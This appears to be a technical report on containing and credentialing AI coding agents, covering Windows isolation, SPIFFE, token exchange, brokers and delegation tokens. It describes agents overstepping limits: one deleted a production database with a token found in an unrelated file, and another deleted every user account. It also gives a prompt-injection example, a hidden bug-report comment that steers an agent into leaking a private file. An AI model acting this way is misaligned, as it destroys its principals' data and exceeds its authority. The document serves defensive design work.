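Alice gives her consent to the host app, the program she is using, and it applies to every MCP server that app uses. If she lets a file-organizing server read her documents, a translation server in the same app can read them too. Servers distributed as MCP bundles, a simpler package format, couldn't run in the separate session during the preview, but Windows has a setting that lets developers run them outside it, with reduced protection, for testing.

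Giving the agent its own session caused some problems. A laptop wouldn't sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. A user who tried to shut down could see a warning that someone else was still using the PC and might lose unsaved work. Some company computers also kept an agent's profile folders after it had finished.

In the longer term, Microsoft wants nobody except the user an agent works for, not even an administrator, to have special access to the agent. This will be hard to achieve because Windows administrators can ordinarily take ownership of any file on the machine, including an agent account's files, so a separate account isn't enough.

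### Microsoft Execution Containers

OpenAI published Wiesen's write-up on 13 May 2026 (*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Microsoft released an early preview of software meant to spare other developers the same work. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), an independent analysis, observed that coding-agent companies had each built their own way to contain the code their agents run, but no operating-system vendor had yet offered one.

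Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is an open-source library. A developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC translates it into controls that the operating system enforces. The agent can't edit the policy. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 announcement from Microsoft reposted on a Windows forum, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but the operating system blocks any attempt to change that configuration.

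MXC offers two main kinds of isolation on Windows, and only one uses a separate account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation as fast, lightweight containment within the user's own environment. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents because programmers need commands to run quickly. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, used process isolation early on.

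*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page on a personal notes site, reports that process isolation uses AppContainer by default and requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later. AppContainer is one of the tools OpenAI rejected. Like Codex's restricted token, it makes Windows check a second identity as well as the user's, but it applies this check to both reads and writes, not just writes. It can also cut a process off from the network without a separate account.

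Wiesen objected that nobody could know in advance what a coding agent would need. MXC makes it easier to write a new policy for each task, but somebody still has to decide what to include. Leaving out a compiler's folder will break the build, and including Alice's whole profile will expose her keys. GitHub's use of MXC suggests that the approach can work for coding, at least with a harness designed for it.

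Session isolation is closer to the agent workspace. Each session runs under a distinct user account and is separate from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows gives the agent either a local identity or one backed by Microsoft Entra, an identity service for organizations, and attributes everything in the session to that identity. Entra also offers agents their own directory entries under the name Entra Agent ID. Microsoft intends session isolation for long-running work and for agents that need a desktop, though it planned to support only sessions without a desktop in the first release.

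Both kinds of isolation depend on the Windows kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let an agent escape from either. Microsoft notes that language models are developing the ability to break out of sandboxes. To address this, it plans to run riskier work in a small virtual machine, but this was still on the roadmap in June.

MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex among the agents that support it and Claude Code among those expected to follow. Codex may still be using its own two accounts, however. In June, Wiesen described OpenAI's work with MXC as exploring new patterns.

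The identity features are less complete than the containment. In the October announcement, Microsoft promised that Entra would "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also says only that Entra "will help" do this. It describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, with tags on its processes and process tokens to show that an agent is responsible.

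Under Microsoft's current recommendation, then, Alice's coding agent would work in her session rather than in a separate account, and Windows would mark what it did. If the systems that make access decisions can read those marks, this would amount to a delegated identity, because they could identify both her and the agent. If the marks appear only in logs, the agent still borrows her identity, but an investigator has a better record.

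### Comparing the designs

| | Codex, elevated sandbox | Agent workspace | MXC session isolation | MXC process isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the account? | Codex's setup program | Windows | Windows | There is no separate account |
| What may the agent's programs read? | Almost everything the user can | Folders open to all users, and six personal folders with consent | What the policy allows | What the policy allows |
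| What limits the network? | A firewall rule on the offline account | Nothing by default | The policy | The policy |
| Whose name is on local activity? | A shared sandbox account | The agent's account | The agent's local or Entra-backed identity | The user's, possibly with a tag |
| What does an administrator do? | Approves the setup | Turns the feature on for the whole computer | Can require it on company computers | Can set company-wide policies once Microsoft releases them |

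Codex's design protects best against damage to files and unwanted connections, and it requires little from Alice after setup. For the bug fix, she could use the offline account and deny it access to her `.ssh` folder. The design is a poor choice for an employer that wants to know which of several agents did something, because OpenAI created the accounts to enforce limits, not to identify individual agents.

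The agent workspace and MXC session isolation do give the agent a named account. As Microsoft described it in the preview, the workspace is designed for an assistant that handles personal documents, and its open internet access is a serious drawback for an agent that reads text from strangers. Session isolation can combine a named account with limits on file and network access, so it seems the best fit for a job like Alice's nightly library update, which runs without her and needs no desktop.

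These names apply mainly on the laptop, though Entra could extend them to company services that use it for logins.

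## Issuing credentials to the agent

A separate account lets Alice's laptop distinguish the agent's actions from hers, but it doesn't identify the agent to the code-hosting site. Network requests don't include the agent's UID or SID, and the site couldn't identify the agent by one anyway, because these identifiers have meaning only on their own machine. UID 1001 could be the coding agent on Alice's laptop and a printing service on Bob's. The site can recognize the agent only by a credential sent with the request.

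### From passwords to brokers

The crudest option is to give the agent Alice's password. The agent can then do anything on the site that she can, often including changing the password, and the site logs its actions as hers.

A static API key is a long random string that a service accepts until somebody deletes it. Alice can create one just for the agent and cancel it without affecting her own login, but Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an "antipattern" for agents. Anyone with a copy can use the key, it doesn't establish who is using it, and it is hard to replace. Such keys are still very common. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 report from Gravitee, a software vendor, in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as principals in their own right.

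A service-account key belongs to an account made for the agent. As Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* puts it, an API key "is a credential, whereas a service account has credentials". An administrator can therefore replace the key while the agent keeps its name, permissions and history. But the key is usually a file that works from any computer until someone deletes it.

A short-lived workload credential expires within minutes or hours, so there is no permanent file to steal. A credential broker adds further protection by never giving the agent the credential.

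| Credential | What a thief can take from the agent | Name in the service's log | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's password | Everything she can do there | Alice | She changes the password |
| Static API key | Whatever the key allows | The key's owner, often Alice | Somebody deletes the key |
| Service-account key | Whatever the agent's account allows | The agent's account | Somebody deletes the key |
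| Short-lived workload credential | The same, until it expires | The agent's account | It expires |
| Credential held by a broker | No credential, but possibly the ability to send requests through the broker | Depends on the credential the broker uses | An administrator changes the broker's rules |

This ranking leaves out permissions, which can matter more. A static key that can only read one public repository is safer than a ten-minute token that can delete every repository. ZITADEL's *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, a post from an identity vendor, describes an unnamed team that gave an agent its own service account so it could manage users. The agent deleted every user, including the administrator, so nobody could log in to repair the damage. The agent had the right kind of account, but with far more permissions than the job required.

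### What a short lifetime changes

If the agent accidentally uploaded a static key to a public repository and nobody noticed for 90 days, a stranger who found it immediately could use it for all 90 days. With a ten-minute token, the stranger would have at most ten minutes, and five on average if the leak was equally likely at any point in the token's life.

That comparison assumes the stranger has only a copy of the token. An intruder who controls the agent's account on the laptop can request a new token whenever the old one expires, just as the agent does, and so keep access for the full ninety days. Short lifetimes therefore protect well against copies left in logs, commits and messages, but poorly against someone who is still on the machine. They also don't prevent damage that takes only seconds.

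Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The alternative is to tie the credential to a private key that the holder must prove they have. In the version Kasselman and colleagues describe, the agent signs a new proof for each request, which a thief who copied only the token couldn't do. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) combines the two kinds. A certificate tied to a private key identifies the calling service, and a bearer token identifies the user it is working for. A thief would have to pass the certificate check to use a stolen token.

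The private key also needs protection. A security chip in the laptop can make the key very hard to copy, though an intruder who controls the agent could still use the chip to sign while they are connected.

### How SPIFFE identifies a program

If a program needs a secret to request its first short-lived credential, someone still has to store that secret as a static key. SPIFFE, the standard for program identities, avoids this by relying on evidence from the machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, software that implements the standard, as a central server that keeps a register of identities and signs credentials, plus a helper program on each machine. SPIRE calls this helper an agent, but it is not an AI agent.

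In SPIFFE, every program has a name that looks like a web address. If Alice's employer ran SPIRE, an administrator could register her coding agent like this, with the laptop's own identifier in place of `LAPTOP_ID`:

```
spire-server entry create \
    -parentID spiffe://example.com/spire/agent/x509pop/LAPTOP_ID \
    -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/agents/coding \
    -selector unix:uid:1001
```

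The `parentID` is the helper on Alice's laptop, the `spiffeID` is the name to issue, and the `selector` is the evidence a program must match to receive it. Here the evidence is that the program runs under UID 1001, the agent's account. The agent then gets its credential as follows:

1. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. This is node attestation. On a server rented from Amazon, the helper presents an identity document from AWS, and the SPIRE server checks it with AWS. A laptop can use a certificate it already has, a key in its security chip, or a join token, which is a password that works once.
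2. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and sends it the entries registered for that laptop.
3. The helper obtains credentials for those entries in advance and keeps them ready.
4. The agent's harness connects to the helper through a Unix socket and requests its identity. It doesn't present a password or key.
5. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling and looks up the UID of that process. This is workload attestation.
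6. The helper finds that 1001 matches the entry and returns the credential for `agents/coding`.

This makes the local account useful to a remote service. The service can't see the UID, but it can check the signature of a server that relied on it. But this evidence can be trusted only as far as the laptop's kernel can. An intruder with root could start a process under UID 1001 and collect the agent's credential.

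The credential is a signed document that contains the program's name and an expiry time. SPIRE can issue it as an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, which comes with a private key. It can also issue a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text that names the service it is meant for. The JWT is a bearer token, so it is easier to steal, but many web services already accept JWTs.

Certificates are renewed automatically. According to Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, programs can keep a connection to the helper open and receive new certificates through it. *Identity & SPIFFE*, the documentation of a developers' toolkit, gives the example of a one-hour certificate. The toolkit fetches a replacement after 45 minutes and holds both until the first expires, so the program never has to stop.

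Kasselman and colleagues suggest that, before renewing a credential, the issuing system could recheck whether the software is intact or how the machine is configured. If the check fails, the agent keeps its access only until its current credential expires, so the delay depends on the credential's lifetime.

### Two agents under one UID

Suppose Alice also runs her nightly library updater under the `agent` account. Both programs then have UID 1001 and match the entry for `agents/coding`, so the helper would give either of them that identity. According to *Agent plugin*, SPIRE's documentation for its Unix check, the check collects only the process's user and groups by default. *AI Identity* states that a rogue process can't simply ask for another program's credential, which is true only if the registered evidence distinguishes the two.

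A malicious test script that the coding agent runs could also connect to the helper's socket and receive the agent's identity. Alice would need a sandbox that hides the socket from the agent's shell commands.

An administrator can make SPIRE also check the path of the program's file or its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of its contents. The helper then needs extra rights to inspect other accounts' processes. The check can tell different programs apart, but not two copies of the same harness, because their files are identical. It can also fail with harnesses written in Python or JavaScript, because the running program is the language's interpreter, which a test script may also use.

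SPIRE can also identify a process by evidence such as its Docker container or systemd service. If Alice starts each agent as a separate systemd service, the helper can distinguish the agents even if they share an account. This also works for systemd's temporary accounts, whose UIDs may change each time the service starts. For permanent accounts, one UID per agent is the simplest solution.

The problem also exists in data centers. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the networking company Solo.io, describes four copies of a trading agent running on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. In a common setup, identity comes from the Kubernetes service account, so all four copies get the same name. If one started buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., an auditor couldn't tell from the name which one it was. Solo.io proposes adding a number for each copy, but acknowledges that access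 rules are hard to write for names that may not exist until an agent starts. A company could write its rules for the shared part of the name and use the number only for investigations.

*AI Identity* describes workload identity as authenticating "the container and not the content", meaning that a valid credential gives no assurance about what the agent will do next. A coding agent following a stranger's hidden instructions passes every SPIRE check, even if it has a unique name, because its UID, file and machine are all correct.

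### Exchanging one identity for another

A service outside the company won't accept credentials from the company's SPIRE server until someone configures it to. Workload identity federation lets a service accept an outside identity and exchange it for a token of its own. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced in June that the feature was generally available, allowing programs to call Claude without a static key.

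An administrator configures three things. For Alice's nightly library updater, they might be:

| Setting | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Identifies an outside system whose signatures Anthropic will accept | The employer's SPIRE server |
| Service account | Gives the program a name at Anthropic | `library-updater` |
| Rule | Connects the two, and sets the permissions and lifetime | A token for `spiffe://example.com/agents/library-updater` may act as `library-updater` for 600 seconds |

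When the updater starts, it gets a JWT from SPIRE and sends it to Anthropic with the number of the rule to apply. Anthropic checks the JWT's signature against the issuer's public keys, which it can fetch from a small add-on to SPIRE. It then checks that the JWT satisfies the rule and returns an access token for the service account. The updater uses this access token to call the model.

The rule can set the access token's lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is an hour, though Anthropic's setup wizard fills in a value of ten minutes. The access token also may last no more than twice the time remaining on the outside token, with a minimum of one minute. SPIRE's JWTs last five minutes by default, so even under a one-hour rule the updater would get ten minutes at most.

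This second limit also prevents a thief from gaining time by waiting. If an outside token lasts J minutes and somebody exchanges it after t minutes, the new token can last up to 2(J − t) minutes. It therefore expires at most 2J − t minutes after SPIRE issued the original, which is never more than 2J minutes, or ten minutes for a five-minute JWT.

Anthropic's software library requests a new token two minutes before the current one expires, so it makes an exchange every eight minutes if tokens last ten. If the exchange is still failing 30 seconds before expiry, the program gets an error. By default, Anthropic accepts an outside JWT only once if it has a unique ID, so a thief who copied one after the updater had exchanged it couldn't exchange it again. The updater therefore needs a new JWT for each exchange, and Anthropic reports that programs retrying with an old one are the usual cause of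 rejections.

A careless setup can lose much of the benefit. By default, the new token has the same access as an ordinary API key for the same workspace, so federation shortens the life of the credential without narrowing its permissions. A rule can also end in a wildcard, so if the administrator wrote `spiffe://example.com/agents/*`, every agent in the company could act as the library updater.

Anthropic's library uses an API key from the environment before it tries federation, so a company that has set up federation correctly can keep using its old key without noticing. Anthropic recommends removing the key everywhere it is set, checking which credential the program now uses, and then deleting the key itself. Stolen copies keep working until the key is deleted.

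OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* describes the same kind of exchange for OpenAI's models and gives separate instructions for Codex. The exchange accepts SPIFFE's JWTs but not its X.509 certificates. A company could therefore use one SPIRE server for both providers, with a separate rule at each.

### Agents that many people share

The library updater doesn't act for any particular person, so its own credential is enough. But *Who's Asking?* (2026), from the payments company Block, warns that an agent service used by hundreds of employees would need enough permissions to act for all of them. It could then become a confused deputy, even if its credential was properly issued.

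Block adds the user's identity to the request. For work that continues after the original request, the agent exchanges a short-lived token that identifies the user for one that identifies both the user and the software, with the software's name taken from its workload identity. Shorter, immediate requests don't yet work this way. They carry the user's verified identity, but the software's name appears only after an exchange. *AI Identity*, citing a 2025 conference talk, names Block as one of the first companies to show that SPIFFE and the related standards work together in production, but Block's own article describes a system it is still extending.

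Red Hat also does not give users SPIFFE identities. Its engineers considered issuing a certificate for each user but rejected the idea because SPIRE registers long-lived programs, while people log in and out all day.

### Where Microsoft keeps an agent's credentials

Microsoft Entra Agent ID splits an agent's identity across several directory entries. It keeps the credentials in a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, rather than in the entry that names the agent. These can be certificates, client secrets (in effect, passwords for programs) or federated credentials, which rely on an outside identity as Anthropic's scheme does.

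| Entry | What it represents | Does it hold credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A kind of agent, such as "library updater" | Yes |
| Agent identity | One deployed agent, such as the payments team's updater | No |
| Agent's user account (optional) | The same agent, for systems that accept only users | No |

When the payments team's updater needs access to a service, its software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain a token in the name of that team's agent identity. The service can then recognize the individual agent, even if twenty teams' updaters use the same blueprint. The company can disable one agent or all twenty. Entra also creates an entry that records the blueprint's presence in the company's directory and can appear in its logs.

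The optional user account is for systems, such as mailboxes and calendars, that must belong to a user. Each agent identity can have only one such account. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the account can't have a password or passkey, and Microsoft deletes it if the company deletes its agent. The account can have a mailbox and appear in the organizational chart.

Keeping credentials on the blueprint leaves fewer secrets to manage, but somebody who stole the blueprint's credential could probably act as any of the twenty updaters, because the blueprint can obtain tokens for every agent identity created from it. A client secret would also bring back the problem of long-lived keys, so a federated credential is the better choice where the agent's host supports one.

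Microsoft advises companies not to use ordinary user accounts for agents. Access rules designed for human logins don't apply correctly to agents, and a routine review of staff accounts might remove an agent's access by mistake. Microsoft also advises against service principals, Entra's usual entries for programs, because they don't require a sponsor and their log entries don't mark the activity as an agent's. It still describes an agent identity as a special kind of service principal.

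### Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach

Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could lead it to reveal them. Leaving credentials out of the text that the harness sends to the model isn't enough if the model can also write shell commands. A command running under the harness's account can usually read the harness's files and print the credentials, and the harness then sends the output to the model.

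A credential broker keeps its stored credentials away from the agent by running under another account or on another machine, much as OpenSSH's monitor kept the private key away from its exposed child process. *AI Identity* describes token vaults, to which the agent presents a reference that is useless anywhere else. The vault then either makes the request itself, so the agent never receives a credential, or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one request.

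Other brokers work at the network boundary, so the agent doesn't have to call them directly. To open Alice's change request, the agent would send an ordinary web request without a token. The network settings would route it to the broker, which would check the destination, add the token and forward the request to the code-hosting site. The broker normally has to decrypt the agent's web traffic to do this, so it can read everything the agent sends through it. The agent's programs must be set to trust the broker's certificate, and the agent must not be able to read the broker's files or change its rules.

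Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes a broker of this type for Claude Tag, the version of Claude that works in Slack. When Claude sends a request to a company's system, Anthropic creates a signed token that lasts ten minutes and identifies both the company and the agent. AWS or Google Cloud can exchange the token for a temporary credential. Anthropic's proxy then adds the result to the request or uses it to sign the request. Neither the model nor its sandbox receives the token or the credential.

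This is federation in the opposite direction, so the customer now has to write the rule for accepting tokens correctly. Anthropic's Claude Tag customers all get tokens from the same issuer, so a company that checked only the signature, destination and expiry time could admit a Claude working for somebody else. Anthropic therefore requires customers to check the organization's ID as well. Its console tests this check for gateways, which are customers' own servers that receive the requests, but customers must test it themselves for the other connection types.

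An AWS credential obtained through the exchange lasts an hour, however late in the token's ten-minute life the exchange takes place. Someone who stole the token and exchanged it in the last minute could therefore have access until nearly 70 minutes after the token was issued.

A broker stops attackers from stealing a credential, but not from misusing it through requests the broker allows. Suppose the stranger uses the hidden comment in the bug report to tell Alice's agent to copy a private source file into a public comment on the same site. If the agent obeys, the broker receives a request from the right agent to an approved site, adds the token and forwards it. The stranger can then read the file without ever having the token. A stricter broker could allow the agent only to open change requests in one repository, but somebody would have to write rules for each service and update them when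 the service changes.

The broker also has to identify its callers. If it accepts any process with UID 1001, a malicious test script running under that UID can use it as easily as the agent can. The remote service may also be unable to identify the agent. As NHIMG's *SPIFFE for AI agents exposes the gap between identity and control* explains, when a proxy presents the certificate, the service authenticates the proxy, not the agent behind it. A company that runs several agents through one broker should give the broker a separate credential for each agent.

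### The PocketOS deletion

The two companies involved in the April 2026 deletion of PocketOS's database have both published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a failed credential in staging (the test environment) by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task, and the volume held the production database.

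PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane didn't know that the token could also delete volumes, and says Railway gave no warning. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it. Both companies published the request itself, which is better evidence.

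Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the deletion. The token was long-lived and had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although the same action on its website had a 48-hour delay. Railway has since recovered the data and added the delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery.

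Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts conflict over whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, some of which can be limited to one environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane seems to be wrong about environments and projects. The complaint about operations is better supported, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to managing domains. Railway does offer finer permissions, but for outside apps that a user authorizes through a login page.

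This affects which measures would have helped:

| Measure | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A separate operating-system account for the agent | Yes, if that account couldn't read the file with the token |
| A token limited to staging | Yes |
| A token limited to the production project | Probably not, because the volume was in production |
| A token that could change only domains | Yes |
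| A short-lived token | Yes, if it had expired after the domain work |
| A broker that checked only the destination | No, if the agent was allowed to use Railway |
| A broker that checked the operation | Yes, if the agent couldn't bypass it with a token from the disk |
| A separate name for the agent in Railway's logs | No |
| A 48-hour delay on deletions | No, but PocketOS could have undone it |

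A project-limited token might not have protected production. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, it would have needed a production token, which might also have been able to delete production volumes. A token limited to staging would have been safe, but it couldn't have done the job PocketOS created the token for.

A broker that checked only the web address of a request couldn't have distinguished a domain change from a deletion either. Railway's API receives different operations at the same address, and the instruction to delete the volume was in the body of the request.

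The easiest way for PocketOS to prevent the incident was probably to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it. A separate account for the agent could have done this without any change at Railway, but only if nobody had copied the token into the shared project. Issuing a better credential would not have been enough on its own, because the agent looked for another one when the first didn't work.

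Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and the agent gets short-lived tokens that it doesn't store on disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools. An agent that can run shell commands can also still call the old API if it finds an old token, so customers such as PocketOS also need to find and delete their existing tokens.

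## Passing a user's authority to the agent

Unlike the nightly library updater, the agent that fixes Alice's bug needs some of her authority, but no more than the job requires. The code-hosting site can give it this limited authority only if the request identifies both Alice and the agent. A delegation token is a signed, expiring credential that records both identities and the limits on what the agent may do for Alice.

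### One principal speaking for another

Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber worked out the underlying logic in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). They define a relation between principals called "speaks for", which they write as an arrow. If A speaks for B, anyone who receives a statement from A may treat it as B's own:

```
If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.
```

A private key speaks for its owner in this sense, so a server treats a login signed with Alice's SSH key as coming from Alice. An agent that borrows Alice's identity also speaks for her, without any limit.

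The theory also includes compound principals. "Agent for Alice" is a principal distinct from both Alice and the agent, and it needs the consent of both. An ACL can list it separately, so a file's owner could let Alice edit the file but let "agent for Alice" only read it. Lampson and colleagues were thinking of workstations that send requests to a file server for whoever has logged in, but the idea applies unchanged to a coding agent.

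### Exchanging two tokens for one

Web services mostly handle delegation through OAuth, the protocol behind the screens where users choose whether to let an app use their account. When the user agrees, an authorization server issues an access token, which the app presents to the service. The token's scope lists the kinds of operation it permits. OAuth's original standard did not specify the token's contents, so services had no common way to record that one principal was acting for another.

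Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard known as RFC 8693, added one in January 2020. For Alice's bug fix, the exchange could work like this:

1. Alice logs in through her employer, and the harness receives a token that identifies her. This is the subject token.
2. The agent obtains a token that identifies itself, for instance from SPIFFE. This is the actor token.
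3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, with the name of the service it wants to use and the scope it wants.
4. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token for that service.

The actor token is optional. With only a subject token, the server can issue a new token in Alice's name but can't record that anyone else is using it. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and the token's recipient can't tell the agent from Alice. It is still safer than copying her password, because the server can give the token a narrow scope and a short life. With delegation, the new token identifies both Alice and the agent. Sending both a subject token and an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the server decides whether to issue a token that names both.

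A decoded delegation token for the bug fix might contain the following. The scope names are invented, since each service defines its own.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/coding" },
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "scope": "code:write change-requests:create",
  "exp": 1796119800
}
```

| Field | Meaning | How the code-hosting site can use it |
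|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, which signed the token | Checks the signature with the issuer's public key |
| `sub` | The subject, whose authority the agent is using | Looks up Alice's permissions |
| `act` | The actor, which is making the request | Looks up the agent's permissions and logs its name |
| `aud` | The audience, the service the token is for | Refuses tokens meant for other services |
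| `scope` | The permitted kinds of operation | Refuses any other kind |
| `exp` | The expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Refuses the token after 10:10 UTC on 1 December 2026 |

The signature prevents the agent from editing any of these fields. The authorization server must still check whether this agent may act for Alice. Her subject token can include a `may_act` field that identifies who is eligible. The server should also authenticate the software that requests the exchange. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

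An agent can easily request a token that is too broad. Suppose it needs to write to the code-hosting site but only read the company's documentation site. If it requests a single token for both sites with the scopes `read` and `write`, it also requests permission to write to the documentation, because every scope applies at every service the token covers. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each site.

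The actor field also doesn't have to indicate whether the actor is an AI agent, a human administrator or an ordinary program. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors or to represent them across different kinds of token. A site that wanted stricter rules for AI agents would therefore have to recognize them by name.

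### When a second agent joins in

Suppose the coding agent passes the testing to another agent, which has to fetch Alice's branch from the code-hosting site. The testing agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, in which one actor record contains another:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/testing",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agents/coding" }
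  }
}
```

The other fields are unchanged. The outer record identifies the current actor, and the inner record identifies the agent that acted before it. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors, listed in the inner records, are "informational only". This conflicts with applying the intersection of permissions to the whole chain. If the coding agent may open repositories 3 to 6 and the testing agent 5 to 8, a site that follows the standard would let the testing agent open all of 5 to 8 for Alice. To limit it to 5 and 6, the authorization server has to put that restriction in the new token's scope, which the site is allowed to consider.

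The history also includes only the handoffs made through a token exchange. If the coding agent instead gives the testing agent its own token, the testing agent can use it, and the site will record the coding agent as the actor.

### Restrictions that an agent can add by itself

An exchange requires a connection to the authorization server every time an agent delegates something. Macaroons, by contrast, are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced them in a 2014 paper.

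They use a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the key. Say the code-hosting site has a secret key K and issues Alice's agent a macaroon with the identifier `id` and one restriction. The agent then adds a second restriction before it passes the macaroon to the testing agent:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = shop")       added by the site
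s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")        added by the coding agent
```

The testing agent receives `id`, both restrictions and `s2`. It could add a third restriction by using `s2` as the key for another step. It can't remove the second restriction, because it would need `s1`, which it can't calculate from `s2`. When the agent makes a request, the site repeats the whole calculation from K, compares the result with `s2` and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

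Authority can only shrink as the macaroon moves along the chain, but the site must understand each restriction, and only a service with the key K can check the macaroon. A plain macaroon also doesn't record which agent added each restriction, so it is less useful for identifying agents than for limiting them.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, describes CAPMAS, a system that uses macaroons for teams of agents. CAPMAS chooses permissions by comparing their meaning with the task description. This first step is the weak one, because the macaroons' hashes stop later agents from widening a grant but don't correct an initial choice that was too broad.

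### Transaction Tokens inside one organization

A single request may involve many programs. When Alice's agent opens a change request, the site's public entry point might call a storage service, a search service and one that emails reviewers. If each received the agent's access token, an attacker who controlled any one of them could use the token for something else.

In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose that the entry point exchange the access token for one that describes a single transaction. The internal services pass this Transaction Token along unchanged, and each one checks its signature, its expiry time and whether it belongs to their organization. The token identifies the user and the program that requested it, and contains a unique transaction number and details that must not change. In the draft's example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares,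 and the token expires after six minutes. It contains the action, the stock and the quantity, so a compromised service further down the chain can't change the order to 1,000 shares without invalidating the signature.

The service that issues Transaction Tokens must never give one a wider scope than the token it received, and if it can't determine the original scope, it must refuse to issue one. It can replace a Transaction Token partway through a transaction, but the new one must permit the same or less and keep the same user, organization and transaction number.

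Two parts of the design depend heavily on local policy. First, a thief who copies a token can replay it until it expires. Services can remember transaction numbers and reject repeats, but this is difficult when several copies of a service don't share memory. Second, an internal program can start a transaction for a user who isn't there, and it may identify that user in an unsigned note. The issuing service must authenticate the program, but its only evidence that the user wanted the transaction is the program's claim. An employer that let agents start transactions this way would need strict rules about which users each agent could name.

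Transaction Tokens record the requesting program, which may be a gateway rather than the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that set it to work.

### Proving possession of a key

All the tokens described so far can be bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines a way to tie OAuth tokens to a key pair that the agent's software holds. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the software creates a signed proof containing the web address, the method (such as GET or POST), the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the key that signed the proof matches the fingerprint.

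DPoP protects against token theft and also discourages agents from sharing tokens. The testing agent couldn't use the coding agent's token unless it also received the key. Otherwise, it would have to make a token exchange, which would put its name in the record.

But the DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request. Some services receive many operations at one address, as Railway did when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. In these services, the proof for a request to change a domain looks much like the proof for a request to delete a volume. DPoP shows that the right software sent the request, but not which operation the request contained.

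DPoP, a standard since September 2023, is already in use, unlike several of the newer proposals. According to the identity vendor WorkOS, the social network Bluesky's protocol requires it for every authorized request, and an open-banking security profile accepts it as one of two options.

### Letting the employer approve the connection

With ordinary OAuth, Alice has to approve each connection between her agent and another service. Her employer's login system isn't involved in the approval and has no view of the connection, even if she uses that system to log in to both the agent and the service. If the agent needs eight services, she has to go through eight approval screens, and her employer has no overview of the connections.

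Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, move the decision to the login system. The pattern is also known as Cross-App Access. In Alice's case:

1. She logs in to the harness through her employer's login system, which gives the harness a signed statement of who she is.
2. The harness sends this statement back to the login system and requests a grant for the code-hosting site.
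3. The login system applies the employer's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it signs a short document that identifies Alice, the agent's software and the site's authorization server.
4. The harness presents the document to that authorization server, which already trusts the employer's login system. It applies its own rules and issues an access token.

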